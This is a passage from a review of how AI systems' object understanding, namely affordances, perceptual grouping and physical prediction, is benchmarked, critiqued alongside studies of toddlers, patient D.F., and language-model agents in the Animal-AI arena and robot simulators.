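A rival explanation is that a handle may speed up the hand on its side because it sticks out that way, not because it can be grasped. People respond faster with the hand on the same side as whatever they are responding to, even if its position is irrelevant (the Simon effect). In one experiment with teapot silhouettes, people were faster on the side of the spout, which stuck out further than the handle. *The effect of grasp compatibility in go/no-go and two-choice tasks* cites handle effects in people who responded with their feet, and notes that the effect often vanishes when experimenters centre the whole object on the screen.

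The best evidence for prepared action comes from experiments that changed what the viewer could do. *Simon says "stay in touch"* (Paavola, Mordkoff and Moore, 2026) describes several in which the handle effect appeared when the object seemed within reach, but not when it was too far away or behind a barrier. In virtual reality, the effect appeared only in people whose avatar could make the right grasp. A handle sticks out just as far behind a barrier, so its position alone does not obviously explain these results.

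However, Paavola and colleagues' own experiment weakens the argument from reach. In it, 96 people in virtual reality pulled a left or right trigger depending on the colour of a pole. The poles had no handles and their position was irrelevant to the task, yet the Simon effect was larger for poles within reach, even when the far poles looked as large and as widely spaced as the near ones. If reach changes the effect of position, a handle effect that depends on reach could be an effect of position too. A faster key press is therefore weak evidence that seeing an object prepares the hand, though it may well do so in some conditions.

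Tests of AI systems have a similar problem, because a handle is often both the part to grasp and the part that sticks out. A system that marks whatever sticks out will often be right about where to hold something, without representing anything about hands.

### Labelled regions

In region benchmarks, people mark the part of an object used for an action, such as the handle of a knife for holding, and the system has to find the same region. AGD20K uses photographs and covers 50 kinds of object and 36 affordances, according to *Affordance-R1* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). 3D AffordanceNet labels points on the surfaces of 3D shapes.

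AGD20K scores compare two heat maps, one from people and one from the system. A common measure, called similarity, scales each map so that its values add up to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel:

SIM = Σ min(*P*ᵢ, *Q*ᵢ).

Suppose a picture of a cup has three pixels, one each for the handle, the rim and the body. People's map gives these pixels 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and the system's map gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The similarity is 0.5, all of it from the handle.

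This calculation doesn't represent the agent. The answer key has one map for each pairing of object and action, so the correct answer is the same for a robot with a suction cup and a person with two hands. SpelkeNet's maps of what is likely to move also leave out the body, because a virtual poke doesn't include the arm that would deliver it.

A question's wording can also make these tests too easy. *Affordance-R1* found that many questions in an earlier dataset were too direct. One asked for the stem of a wine glass that someone could hold, so a system could answer it by finding the stem. *Affordance-R1* used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions, and the new version of this one asks where to place your thumb and forefinger to pour wine into the glass. Training on the rewritten questions instead of the originals raised a model's similarity score on AGD20K from 0.30 to 0.36. The new question is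 better because it doesn't name the part, but it assumes a human hand even more explicitly than the old one.

### Questions about use: A4Bench

*Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. Of these, 1,282 concern "constitutive" affordances, which follow from an object's shape, size or material, and 718 concern "transformative" affordances, which depend on circumstances. Some of the transformative questions involve misleading objects, such as a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant. Others concern differences between cultures or changes over time, such as concrete that people can walk on once it has set. The rest concern individual users. For example, a pushchair can seat a baby but not an adult.

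The table gives the percentage of questions answered exactly right. The ranges for people run from the worst to the best result.

| Questions | People | Gemini 2.0 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | 82–86 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Misleading objects | 84–87 | 67.4 | 46.0 | 44.9 |
| Changes over time | 81–84 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 1.4 |
| Culture | 79–85 | 13.6 | 24.6 | 0.9 |
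| Individual users | 76–82 | 4.4 | 12.3 | under 0.1 |
| All | 81–85 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 5.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score of the 17 models. All 17 date from April 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

The scores also understate what the models knew. Many questions have more than one right answer, and a model gets credit only if it picks all of them and nothing else. One question shows a compass and offers five descriptions, of which three seem to be right: it shows direction, it helps with navigation in the wilderness, and it works by the Earth's magnetic field. A model that picked only the first two would score zero. Such omissions were evidently common. About 68% of the options Gemini chose were right, but it found only 39% of the right options. The question writers had also revised their questions until a model got them wrong, so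 low scores from similar models are unsurprising.

Another problem with the compass question is that it mostly tests function rather than affordance. Working by magnetism isn't an action that a compass makes possible for anyone. One of the wrong options, drawing circles, is true of a different tool with the same name. A model could answer the question from an encyclopaedia entry once it had recognised the object.

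The questions about individual users come much closer to the relational definition, and people did fairly well on them. But they make up only about a tenth of the benchmark, so a model could fail all of them and still score about 90%.

### Objects in unusual roles

*Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on problems like using a chair as a ladder. In one example, someone needs to open a taped box and can use the serrated edge of a key. The model first sees the whole scene and can ask for closer views of objects and their parts. It then has to choose an object and say which part to use.

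GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5% of the 333 tasks, but the right object and part in only 19.2%. Qwen3-VL-32B did best, choosing both correctly in 24.0%. Models that chose the wrong part had often chosen the right object, so finding the object was not the only difficulty.

These tasks separate affordance from usual function better than A4Bench does, because knowing what a key is for doesn't help with opening a box. If models were relying mainly on common associations, they should have done better when the unusual use was fairly familiar, but they did not. Qian and colleagues suggest that familiar uses may be harder because more objects in the scene seem suitable. Only one object and part counts as correct, so a model could also lose marks for choosing a sensible alternative.

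Training can raise the low scores. A small Qwen model improved from 15.6% to 41.7% after training on 868 separate tasks. But even a perfect score would apply to only one kind of user. Cutting tape with a key requires fingers that can grip the key, and the tasks don't account for whether the agent has them.

### The same objects for different robots

Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026), in *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, varied the body. They described six small cylindrical robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which were current in September 2025. Each robot could do one thing: scoop, push, pick, lift, cut or collect. The scooping robot could pick up objects under a kilogram and no more than 30 cm wide. The researchers showed the models real and generated scenes containing 100 kinds of object and asked them to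 list what the robot could do with each one. They also described a humanoid robot with a person's abilities.

The answers were scored by F1, which is 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of correct affordances the model listed, *FP* the number of wrong ones and *FN* the number it missed. Gemini had the highest average across the six robots, 0.50. For the humanoid, Claude scored 0.53, GPT-5 0.51 and Gemini 0.36. Models lost marks mostly by missing affordances. For example, a model that lists 35 of 100 affordances and adds 5 wrong ones has an F1 of 70/(70 + 5 + 65), or 0.50.

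Some errors suggest the models did not work out what the body could do. The lifting robot was half a metre tall and had to get underneath an object to lift it, yet GPT-5 and Claude often listed things lying on the floor as liftable. But the labels included only one object this robot could lift, so the F1 score for this robot means little.

Other errors are partly due to the scoring. Models often said the humanoid could throw a tennis ball or squeeze a soft toy. Both are real affordances, but the answer key contained only pushing, picking and lifting. The key for the cutting robot is also open to dispute. The robot could cut paper, plastic or wood, and Jones and colleagues count a golf ball and a screwdriver as mistakes, although golf balls usually have a plastic cover and many screwdrivers have a plastic handle.

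High scores can mislead too. Models did much better on pushing when given a description of the pushing robot than when given one of the humanoid. Jones and colleagues take this as a sign that the physical description grounded the models' reasoning. But the description says that the robot can push things, so a model could have copied the verb and attached it to every object in the picture. That would have worked well, because the labels count nearly all the objects as pushable.

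### From labels to grasps

A robot that tries to lift a mug tests the affordance directly, because its own body helps determine whether it succeeds. Yaseen, Thill and Raja (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation*, used this kind of test to check regions that people had labelled as places to grasp or wrap a hand around. They simulated a robot arm with two interchangeable grippers, one that opens to 85 mm and one to 140 mm. At each labelled point, the robot tried to pick up the object from five directions. The researchers kept the label for a gripper only if at least one attempt with it succeeded.

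They also used the objects' measurements to work out which ones each gripper could wrap around.

| Object | Size (mm) | 85 mm gripper | 140 mm gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can | 102 × 68 × 68 | Yes | Yes |
| Smaller mug | 100 × 81 × 72 | Yes | Yes |
| Larger mug | 117 × 93 × 81 | No | Yes |
| Coffee can | 140 × 103 × 102 | No | Yes |
| Pitcher | 242 × 149 × 145 | No | No |

A person could reasonably label the body of either mug as something to wrap a hand around. That label is correct for both mugs with the wide gripper, but only for the smaller mug with the narrow one.

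Yaseen and colleagues then trained networks to predict where grasps would succeed. A network trained on the narrow gripper's results found only 27% of the points where the wide gripper could wrap around an object. A network trained on the wide gripper's results found 63% of those points for the narrow gripper. For ordinary grasping, such as holding a tool by its handle, the direction of transfer made little difference. Knowledge of one body can therefore carry over to another for some actions and not for others.

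Their other main result is weaker than they suggest. Giving a network the gripper's measurements, along with the arm's reach and joint limits, improved its average overlap with the correct regions by only 1.18 percentage points. The two robots differed only in how far the gripper opened, and Yaseen and colleagues expect a larger gain for bodies that differ more. They also tried grasps only where people had already put a label, so the method can only remove places that don't suit a robot, and it misses any that suit a robot but not a person. All the grasps were simulated. Even so, a high score against these labels is better evidence about action than one on AGD20K, because a label counted only if the robot lifted the object.

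### When the body never changes

Suppose one system has memorised that people hold mugs by the handle and stand on stairs, while another compares each object's size with the agent's. If every question concerns an adult human, both can get full marks. A high score then supports the claim that the system knows how people normally use things. That knowledge is useful for an assistant that advises people, and probably for a robot with a hand much like ours. But the score gives no reason to expect the right answer for a toddler, or for a gripper that opens to 85 mm.

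Testing with a single robot doesn't solve the problem, even if the robot physically picks things up. The system may learn which objects that robot can lift without learning why, as the network trained on the narrow gripper seems to have done.

Researchers could separate the two systems by asking about the same object for two different bodies and giving credit only if both answers are right. For the larger mug, the answer should be no for the narrow gripper and yes for the wide one. The test would also need the soup can and the pitcher, because otherwise a system could pass by always answering no for the narrow gripper and yes for the wide one. The question should give the gripper's measurements but not what it can pick up, so that the system has to work that out from the object.

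## Integration: the argument that separate tests miss something

Most benchmarks for object understanding test one capacity at a time. Rutar and colleagues argue that such tests can't show whether a system's capacities work together. Suppose a robot sees a cup on a saucer. It might outline both correctly, predict that a dropped cup will fall, and mark the handle as the place to hold. But if the program that plans its grip doesn't use the outlines, its fingers may close on the saucer as well.

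### The argument and the grid

The argument has four steps:

1. Object understanding rests on three capacities: perceptual grouping, predicting how objects behave, and identifying affordances.
2. In people and other animals, these capacities feed one another.
3. Most AI benchmarks test one capacity and supply whatever the others would have produced.
4. A good score therefore can't reveal that a system's capacities are not integrated.

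There is good evidence that people's capacities affect one another. Four-month-olds use the way surfaces move to decide which parts belong to one object. Rutar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people saw a picture of a hand and then an ambiguous drawing. If the hand was shaped for a whole-hand grip, people were more likely to see the drawing as something they would hold that way.

Rutar and colleagues then sort AI research by how much a system knows about the world and how much it interacts with it. The table shows where they put some of their examples.

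| | Little or no interaction | A lot of interaction |
|---|---|---|
| A lot of world knowledge | Segment Anything; Flamingo, a vision-language model; ShapeLLM, a language model that takes 3D shapes | LLM-AAI, in which a language model controls an agent in a simulated arena; Embodied Agent Interface, which tests language models on household tasks |
| Little world knowledge | MONet and SOLV, which divide images and videos into objects; PartNet, a collection of 3D shapes with labelled parts | PHYRE and OGRE, two sets of physics puzzles; the Neural Physics Engine, which predicts how objects move; Physion |

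According to Rutar and colleagues, the systems at the bottom left group pixels but do not predict what objects will do. Those at the bottom right predict motion but are given the objects in advance. The systems at the top left can identify what things are for, but rely on scenes that someone has already divided up. Only work at the top right requires all three capacities, and there is little of it. Rutar and colleagues think LLM-AAI is the most promising example, because the agent has to find objects, predict what they will do and act on them. They add that its language models learned about objects before they had a body to control, and that only further training can update the models.

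The grid is a useful map of the research, but neither of its dimensions measures integration. An agent could learn by trial and error to push a block onto a switch without representing the block as something it could also climb. Four-month-olds can barely reach, yet they already use motion in grouping. Some of the placements are also odd. Models tested on Physion watch videos without interacting with anything. Embodied Agent Interface represents its tasks in language, as objects with states and possible actions, so it supplies the grouping, as the tests at the bottom right are said to do.

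### Four meanings of integration

Rutar and colleagues mostly use "functional integration" to mean that one capacity uses another's output, though "integration" could also mean correlated scores or a shared representation. Much of their evidence concerns which capacities a system has, rather than whether one uses another's output.

| Meaning | Evidence it needs | Why that isn't enough for the others |
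|---|---|---|
| The system has all the capacities | A good score on a valid test of each | The capacities may never affect one another |
| Scores on the capacities are correlated | Correlations across many systems, allowing for general ability | Larger models may simply be better at everything |
| The capacities share one representation | Altering the representation changes performance on tests of each | A shared representation can also mix up things that should stay separate |
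| One capacity uses another's output | Changing that output changes what the other capacity produces, in the right way | The system may lack some of the other capacities |

Correlated scores are the weakest of the four kinds of evidence that capacities work together. Desai and colleagues found that language models' rankings on text benchmarks agreed about as well across concepts as within them, but this does not show that the models use their knowledge when they reason. Integrated capacities can also have uncorrelated scores. For example, if a group of robots all use an object's outline to plan a grip, but differ in camera quality and, independently, in hand strength, the best robots at outlining may not be the best at lifting.

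A shared representation also does not guarantee that a system uses the information in it. For example, Xie and Alanwar found that V-JEPA 2's predictor made little use of the encoder's information about a ball hidden in a box.

To show that a system uses one capacity's output in another, researchers have to change that output and check whether the second capacity's output changes as it should. For example, two videos might each show two boxes side by side, touching. In one, someone slides the left box a little and the right one stays put. In the other, both boxes move together because they are joined. If each box weighs 1.5 kg and a robot can lift 2 kg, it can lift the left box in the first video but not in the second. Since both videos end with the same picture, a system that answers correctly in both cases has probably used the motion to decide what counts as one object, and then used that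 to decide what the robot can lift. Researchers would still need to rule out a simple rule linking joint motion with "can't lift", which they could do by adding a robot that can lift 4 kg.

### Checking the premises

Rutar and colleagues say that their list of three capacities is not exhaustive. It does not list object identity separately, for instance, so a system could combine all three capacities and still confuse two identical cups. This barely weakens the argument, which would work with any list of two or more capacities, but a test combining these three would not fully test object understanding.

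The claim that the capacities contribute to one another is well supported, but Rutar and colleagues sometimes go further and suggest that each *depends* on the others. They reason that if perceptual grouping relies on the other two capacities, developers must model all three. Yet they also say that MONet excels at perceptual grouping but can't predict motion or identify affordances. If that is right, grouping doesn't always need the other two. Alternatively, MONet's scores on simple synthetic scenes may not measure grouping as psychologists understand it, which would be an argument about the scores' validity.

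The claim about ready-made inputs is true of some tests but not others. The Neural Physics Engine starts from separate objects, and so do the Physion models that receive the true state of the scene. But Physion also tests models on raw video, and those models have to do their own grouping or manage without it. The same is true of Flamingo, which takes whole images and videos. Segment Anything is an even clearer exception because all it does is divide up images, although Rutar and colleagues put it in a part of the grid whose models they say often lack perceptual grouping.

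A larger problem is that the paper often treats the limits of particular systems as evidence that benchmarks miss something. It even calls MONet and Segment Anything benchmarks, though both are models that researchers evaluate on separate sets of images. MONet's inability to predict a collision doesn't show that a benchmark can't detect missing integration. To show that, someone would have to find a system that lacks integration and still scores well on the benchmark.

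V-JEPA 2 comes close to being such a system, since it did well on IntPhys but had trouble with the ball in the box. These results support Rutar and colleagues' conclusion better than most of their own examples do, although IntPhys was not designed to test containers.

The paper ends with the stronger claim that genuine object understanding requires an architecture in which the capacities develop together. This claim about how to build AI systems doesn't follow from any weakness in the tests. Developers might build the capacities separately and connect them later.

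### Toddlers who look in the wrong place

If human object understanding were fully integrated, a child who knew that solid things block one another would use that knowledge to find a toy. In a 1992 study by Spelke and her colleagues, four-month-olds looked longer when a falling ball turned up below a shelf that should have stopped it. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the Outcomes of Physical Events*, adapted this test into a search game for two-year-olds.

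The children watched three times as a ball fell behind a screen onto the floor of a small stage. The experimenters then added a shelf, with one cup on it and another underneath, and dropped the ball behind the screen again. When they took the screen away, the children had to find the ball, which could only be in the upper cup.

| Children and condition | Chose the upper cup |
|---|---|
| Two-year-olds, shelf added after the ball had landed on the floor | 40% |
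| Two-year-olds, shelf there from the start | 80% |
| Two-year-olds, ball hidden in a cup without being dropped | 83% |
| Two-and-a-half-year-olds, shelf added after the ball had landed on the floor | 93% |

Most of the younger children looked under the shelf, even though children with no clue to the ball's location preferred the upper cup, probably because it was easier to reach. The younger children seemed to search wherever they had seen the ball land before. This habit led them to the correct cup when the shelf had been there from the start, so a test with only that condition would have made two-year-olds seem to understand solidity.

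Habit doesn't explain all of the errors. In another of Hood and colleagues' experiments, 20 two-year-olds searched for a falling toy without first seeing it land anywhere. The shelf was only sometimes in place. The children were right 45% of the time, no better than guessing, although having to guess on earlier trials may have encouraged them to search at random.

*Object and event representation in toddlers* (Keen and Shutts, 2007) describes a harder game that Berthier and colleagues introduced in 2000. A ball rolls down a ramp behind a screen with four doors and stops at a barrier, whose top sticks up above the screen. To find the ball, the child only has to open the door next to the barrier. No two-year-old in the original study did better than chance, and children generally don't solve it until they are about three.

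Researchers then made the game easier in various ways to find out what was going wrong:

- They let children see the ball stop before lowering the screen, so that nobody had to work out what the barrier would do. Only 2 of 18 two-year-olds beat chance.
- They wrapped the barrier in flashing red lights, and in another version made the ball hit it with a loud clunk. Success rose by a few percentage points at most.
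- They tracked children's eyes. Two-year-olds looked at the barrier on only 20% of trials, and when they did, they chose the right door 25% of the time, which is what guessing would give.
- They attached a pompom on a stalk to a toy car and let it show through a window in the door. Nearly all the children now found the car. When the barrier showed through the window instead, they were back at chance.

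Two-year-olds did respond to the barrier when they only had to watch. In a 2006 experiment by Mash and colleagues, a puppet opened one of the doors and found nothing there. Children looked longer if it was the door where the ball should have been. In a separate game, they had to stand a doll on the ramp to catch the ball. They placed it correctly 49% of the time when they could see the whole ramp, but only 32% when they had to choose among four doors. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an open ramp has many more wrong places than a screen with four doors.

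Keen and Shutts conclude that toddlers have trouble combining the ball, the barrier and the door when they have to imagine where these are. Hood and colleagues suggest that two-year-olds can't readily use what they know about solidity to make a prediction, though they can notice afterwards that something is wrong. On both accounts, the child has a capacity but can't yet use it in search.

However, this interpretation depends on looking time. If babies who look longer at a ball under a shelf are responding to something other than solidity, as critics of the method suspect, toddlers may not have learned about solidity yet. Mash's experiment makes this less likely, since it found signs that children know about solidity at the same age they fail the search game. It also varied the direction the ball rolled, so the wrong location was no newer to the children than the right one.

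### Patient D.F.

Brain damage can separate capacities in adults as well. In 1988, fumes from a water heater left a 34-year-old woman, known to researchers as D.F., with brain damage. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) reports that she could still see colours and textures fairly well but could no longer recognise things by their shape. She couldn't tell a square block from an oblong one with the same area.

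Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, reported that D.F. nevertheless moved her hand and fingers accurately towards the same objects. In a well-known test, the experimenters turned a large slot to various angles. D.F.'s reports of the angle had little or no relation to the real one, but when she posted a card through the slot, her hand began turning the right way as soon as it started to move. Her finger and thumb also opened by the right amount as she reached for a block, but she was guessing when she used them to show its width.

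*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) also describes a patient, R.V., with the opposite problem to D.F.'s. R.V. could tell irregular shapes apart, but when she picked them up she put her fingers in the wrong places and often lost her grip. Milner and Goodale explain the two cases by dividing the brain's visual system into two streams. The ventral stream runs towards the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movement. D.F.'s main damage is in the ventral stream, and R.V.'s is in the parietal lobe.

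D.F.'s case is less clear-cut than short summaries suggest. She also has damage in the dorsal stream, and in a later comparison with 20 healthy people she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card. Thomas Schenk used a mirror so that D.F. could see blocks but not touch them, and her grip no longer matched their width. He concluded that she normally relies on touch to correct her grip. Whitwell and colleagues reply that reaching for something that isn't there is pretending to grasp, which depends on the damaged ventral stream. They have defended the two-stream theory for decades, so they are not neutral, but their point about the size of the effect is strong. Across several studies, D.F.'s grip was only modestly worse than normal, while her estimates of width stayed at chance.

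Her failures are at least as informative as her successes, because many occur when the dorsal stream seems to need input from the ventral stream.

| Task | What D.F. did |
|---|---|
| Post a card through a slot | Did it almost normally |
| Post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped hole | Got it right about half the time; most errors were about 90 degrees out |
| Pick up a block | Opened her hand roughly in proportion to its width |
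| Show how she would pick up a block removed two seconds earlier | Opened her hand without regard to its width |
| Pick up a tool | Matched her grip to its size and angle, but made mistakes about which part to hold for using it |

Her errors with the T shape suggest she could line up her hand with one edge but couldn't combine two edges into a shape. Her failure after a delay wasn't a general loss of memory, since she opened her hand wider for an imaginary orange than for an imaginary strawberry. Healthy people can still match their grip to a block's width 30 seconds after last seeing it.

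Milner describes an experiment on healthy people that supports the same explanation. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt an area in the dorsal stream, both immediate and delayed grasping got worse. When they disrupted an area in the ventral stream, only delayed grasping got worse. Showing functional integration requires this kind of evidence, in which interfering with one process produces a specific change in another.

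*Perceiving affordances and the problem of visually indiscernible kinds* suggests that D.F. can arguably still perceive affordances, despite failing to choose the best part of an object to hold when using it. If so, perceiving affordances is not a single capacity. A person may be able to see that a hammer is graspable from its size and angle alone, but must recognise it as a hammer to see where to hold it for driving in a nail.

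### Integration as a standard

These cases undermine the idea that a capacity can't work at all without the others. D.F. can pick up a block whose shape she can't perceive, so a robot might not need to recognise shapes to do the same. The cases also make it hard to treat integration as something a mind or system simply has or lacks. Two-year-olds understand a good deal about objects, even though they search under the shelf. It makes more sense to ask about particular connections, such as whether a child takes solidity into account when she searches, or a robot uses an object's outline when it plans a grip.

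But the same cases support Rutar and colleagues' main point about tests. D.F. would score nearly normally on a benchmark of card posting and block grasping, which would not reveal her inability to use shape in anything more complicated. Looking times would make two-year-olds seem to have knowledge that they can't use in the search game. In both cases, success on a narrow test poorly predicted how the person would do on tasks that required one process to use the results of another.

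D.F.'s case is weaker evidence about learning, because she had 34 years of normal vision before the accident, and her dorsal stream may have developed with constant help from the ventral stream. In Spelke's theory, children similarly use motion to find their first objects and then learn what objects usually look like. Two capacities might therefore depend on each other during learning and still be separable later. The two visual streams also don't correspond neatly to grouping, prediction and affordances, so the case shows that visual capacities can separate, but not that these three would.

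### The case for isolated tests

Failure on a task that requires several capacities doesn't show which one failed. Keen and Shutts list seven possible sources of difficulty in the four-door game, including keeping track of the hidden ball and noticing the barrier. Any of them could lead to opening the wrong door. Researchers made progress by designing narrower tasks that removed one difficulty at a time. Even D.F.'s problem was found through two narrow tests that used the same slot.

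Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, take a similar approach to AI. Their benchmark, WM-ABench, has more than 100,000 questions from six simulators. It divides understanding of a scene into 23 parts, such as judging colour, speed or position and predicting the result of a push. The researchers change one factor at a time and keep the rest of the scene fixed. For questions about what happens next, they create wrong answers by simulating a different action from the same starting point, or the same action from a different starting point, so the wrong pictures look much like the right one.

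The results show differences that a single score for intuitive physics would have hidden. Qwen2-VL, the best of the main group of models, averaged 67.7% on perception and 47.5% on prediction. In one simulator, it correctly predicted the result of dropping an object 95.3% of the time and of lifting one 91.4% of the time, but was close to chance on pushing. Its accuracy on drops fell to 59.2% in scenes from Physion. The gap between these two tests of the same ability also shows that isolating an ability doesn't guarantee a valid measure of it.

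Gao and colleagues also tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, on smaller samples. These models did about as well as people at comparing sizes. When they had to combine several views to locate something, they scored no higher than 70%, while people scored over 90%. The models date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

Changing one factor at a time also reveals influences that shouldn't be there. Models tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones, for instance. To measure such effects, Gao and colleagues calculate

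s-RE = (1/*N*) Σ |*p̄* − *p*ᵢ| / *p̄*,

where *p*ᵢ is a model's accuracy with version *i* of the irrelevant factor, *p̄* is its average accuracy and *N* is the number of versions. If a model counts red objects correctly 60% of the time, green ones 70% and blue ones 80%, the average is 70% and s-RE is about 9.5%. The effect of colour on counting ranged from 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 17% for Qwen2.5-VL. Small values are hard to interpret, because the formula ignores the direction of each difference and so turns random variation into a positive score. With 100 questions per colour and no real effect, a model with 70% accuracy would get about 4% on average.

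Entangled judgements of this kind complicate the case for integration. A system that lets colour affect its judgement of speed has connected two things it would do better to keep separate. Good integration means using information where it is relevant and ignoring it elsewhere. In this case, testing one ability at a time was the right way to find a fault in how a model combined information.

Gao and colleagues agree that testing abilities only in isolation gives a partial view, and some items in their benchmark, WM-ABench, combine events, such as two balls hitting a third. The best models in the main group scored 40.2% on these collisions, compared with 84% for people.

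They also tested whether poor perception explained the models' poor predictions. They selected scenes in which all the models had answered the relevant perception questions correctly, then looked at four models' predictions for those scenes. Accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points for sliding and dropping, and changed by about a point or less for collisions, mostly downwards. If perception were the main obstacle, accuracy should have risen far more. For example, a model that knew all the relevant physics but perceived only 70% of scenes correctly, and guessed among four options for the rest, would score 77.5% overall and 100% on the selected scenes.

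Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack physical knowledge. But the results would look the same if a model had the knowledge and failed to apply it to what it saw, much as two-year-olds seem to do with the barrier. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each model three questions about the same scene. The first would test what the model sees. The second would describe the scene accurately in words and ask what happens next. The third would ask for the same prediction from the video alone. Physion's comparison between video and ready-made objects can't separate the two explanations, because different models received the two kinds of input.

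If a model truly perceives 80% of the scenes and can predict the outcome of 90% from a description, it must be able to do both for at least 70%. The two weaknesses together would then not explain a score as low as 50% on the video question. Researchers would still have to check that the video question didn't require something extra, such as a longer memory. They could then investigate whether the model failed to use what it perceived when it made its predictions.

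## Tests that require several capacities at once

To fetch food that it has seen roll behind a wall, an animal has to pick out the food, remember that it is there and find a way around the wall. Animal-AI is a simulated laboratory for testing artificial agents on problems of this kind. Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Animal-AI Environment*, along with a set of tests based on experiments with animals.

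### The Animal-AI arena

The agent is a ball in a fenced square arena 40 times as wide as itself. It can move forwards or backwards and turn. Touching a green or yellow sphere earns a reward, and touching a red sphere or a red "death zone" lowers the score and ends the attempt. The score also falls steadily with time. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks.

The original testbed has 300 tasks with three variants each, arranged in ten levels. The first level only requires the agent to fetch food in an open arena. Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe some of the harder tasks:

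- In a radial maze, the agent starts in the middle and has to collect a reward from the end of each of eight arms.
- In a version of the trap-tube test, pushing one block knocks the reward into a death zone and pushing another does not.
- In a version of the string-pulling test, the reward sits in a death zone, and only a U-shaped block can pull it out.
- In a task based on work with chicks, the lights go out while the reward rolls behind a wall.

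The string-pulling task tests affordances for an unusual body. The agent has no hands, so it has to see that the U-shaped block can hook the reward when a ball pushes or drags the block.

The tests began as a competition in 2019, and the organisers kept them secret so that nobody could train an agent on them. More than 60 entrants took part. The two best outperformed children aged 6 to 10 at fetching food, but the children did better overall. Voudouris and colleagues later trained Dreamer-v3, a learning system that builds a model of its surroundings, on one variant of every task. It would have come 25th out of 64 in the competition. A hand-written agent that approaches rewards and steers round obstacles would have come 27th, so a fairly high rank doesn't require much understanding of objects.

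### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) put three language models in control of the agent: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its setup, LLM-AAI, is the example that Rutar and colleagues found most promising. Each model received a picture of the arena and replied with a short script that could use three commands: go a certain distance, turn by a certain angle, or think aloud. The software ran the script and sent back a new picture.

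The models attempted 40 tasks, four from each level, three times each. Mecattaf and colleagues compared them with 59 children aged 6 to 10 who had played the same tasks and with the ten best competition entrants. The models passed some tasks in the two easiest levels and a few in three others. They did not beat the competition entrants on any level, and the children did clearly better overall. Adding a worked example with pictures to the prompt made no notable difference on the first three levels, although GPT-4o improved enough on obstacles to reach the bottom of the children's typical range.

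Mecattaf and colleagues conclude that the models may lack the physical common sense that children have, but they also give several other possible reasons for the low scores. A model that turned the agent through 180 degrees saw only the final view, so it could miss a reward it had turned past. Models often aimed slightly to one side of a reward and rolled past it. The models could use at most 30 scripts per attempt, whereas the children and the competition entrants could adjust their movements at every moment. On some tasks, steering may have been harder than understanding the objects.

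The tests are said to have construct validity because they come from established animal research. That argument is only partly convincing. A psychologist who hides food from a chimpanzee can usually assume that the chimpanzee can walk over and pick it up, but the same test given to a language model also measures whether the model can steer.

The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have published results on the same 40 tasks for the models of late 2026, but researchers have tested newer models in similar environments. *SpatialWorld* (2026) reports that GPT-5 completed 14.4% of the benchmark's physical tasks, the best result of any model, and that GPT-5.4 completed 6.6%. Most of the completed tasks were short, such as turning on a device.

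*RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on 84 simulated robot tasks, from handling objects to driving and flying. The models wrote programs to segment images, worked out the geometry of the cameras and calculated how the robot would move, but they did not reliably complete the tasks. A robot might reach the position the model had chosen after losing the object it was supposed to bring, or a model might stop because it wrongly judged the task complete. Astra succeeded more often on tasks involving spatial goals or careful contact, and Opus 5.5 on tasks involving balance or timing.

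These results are better evidence of missing connections than the 2024 scores, because the records show some of the parts working. *DeepPHY* (2025) found a similar gap in older models, which could describe physical events better than they could use that knowledge to control them. But a robot can also lose an object because of a poor grip, even if it has kept track of it. Some RobotWorld tasks also give the model measurements of the objects, so it does not always have to find them in the picture.

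### Permanence in agents that learn by trial and error

Researchers can learn more by pairing each difficult task with a control that removes one difficulty. Voudouris, Donnelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* with a test suite called O-PIAAGETS. It contains more than 12,000 permanence tasks, along with simpler tasks that have a similar layout but leave the reward in view.

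Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used three kinds of task from the suite:

- **Cups.** A reward drops behind one of three walls. The agent has to climb the right ramp to get it and can't come back if it chooses the wrong one.
- **Grid.** A reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
- **Chick.** A reward rolls to one side and ends up behind a wall. In some versions the lights go out before it has clearly gone left or right, so the agent has to work out where it must be, for example because only one wall is tall enough to hide it.

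In the controls, the walls are transparent or missing, the holes are shallow, or the reward stops in the open.

They trained five agents with Dreamer-v3 and five with PPO, an older learning method, giving each a different mixture of tasks. For comparison, they tested 30 children aged 4 to 7, agents that moved at random, and a rule-following agent. The rule-following agent went towards any reward it could see, avoided death zones and went round walls, but had no memory. The artificial agents attempted 4,202 tasks, of which 1,830 required object permanence. The children played 38 of the object permanence tasks.

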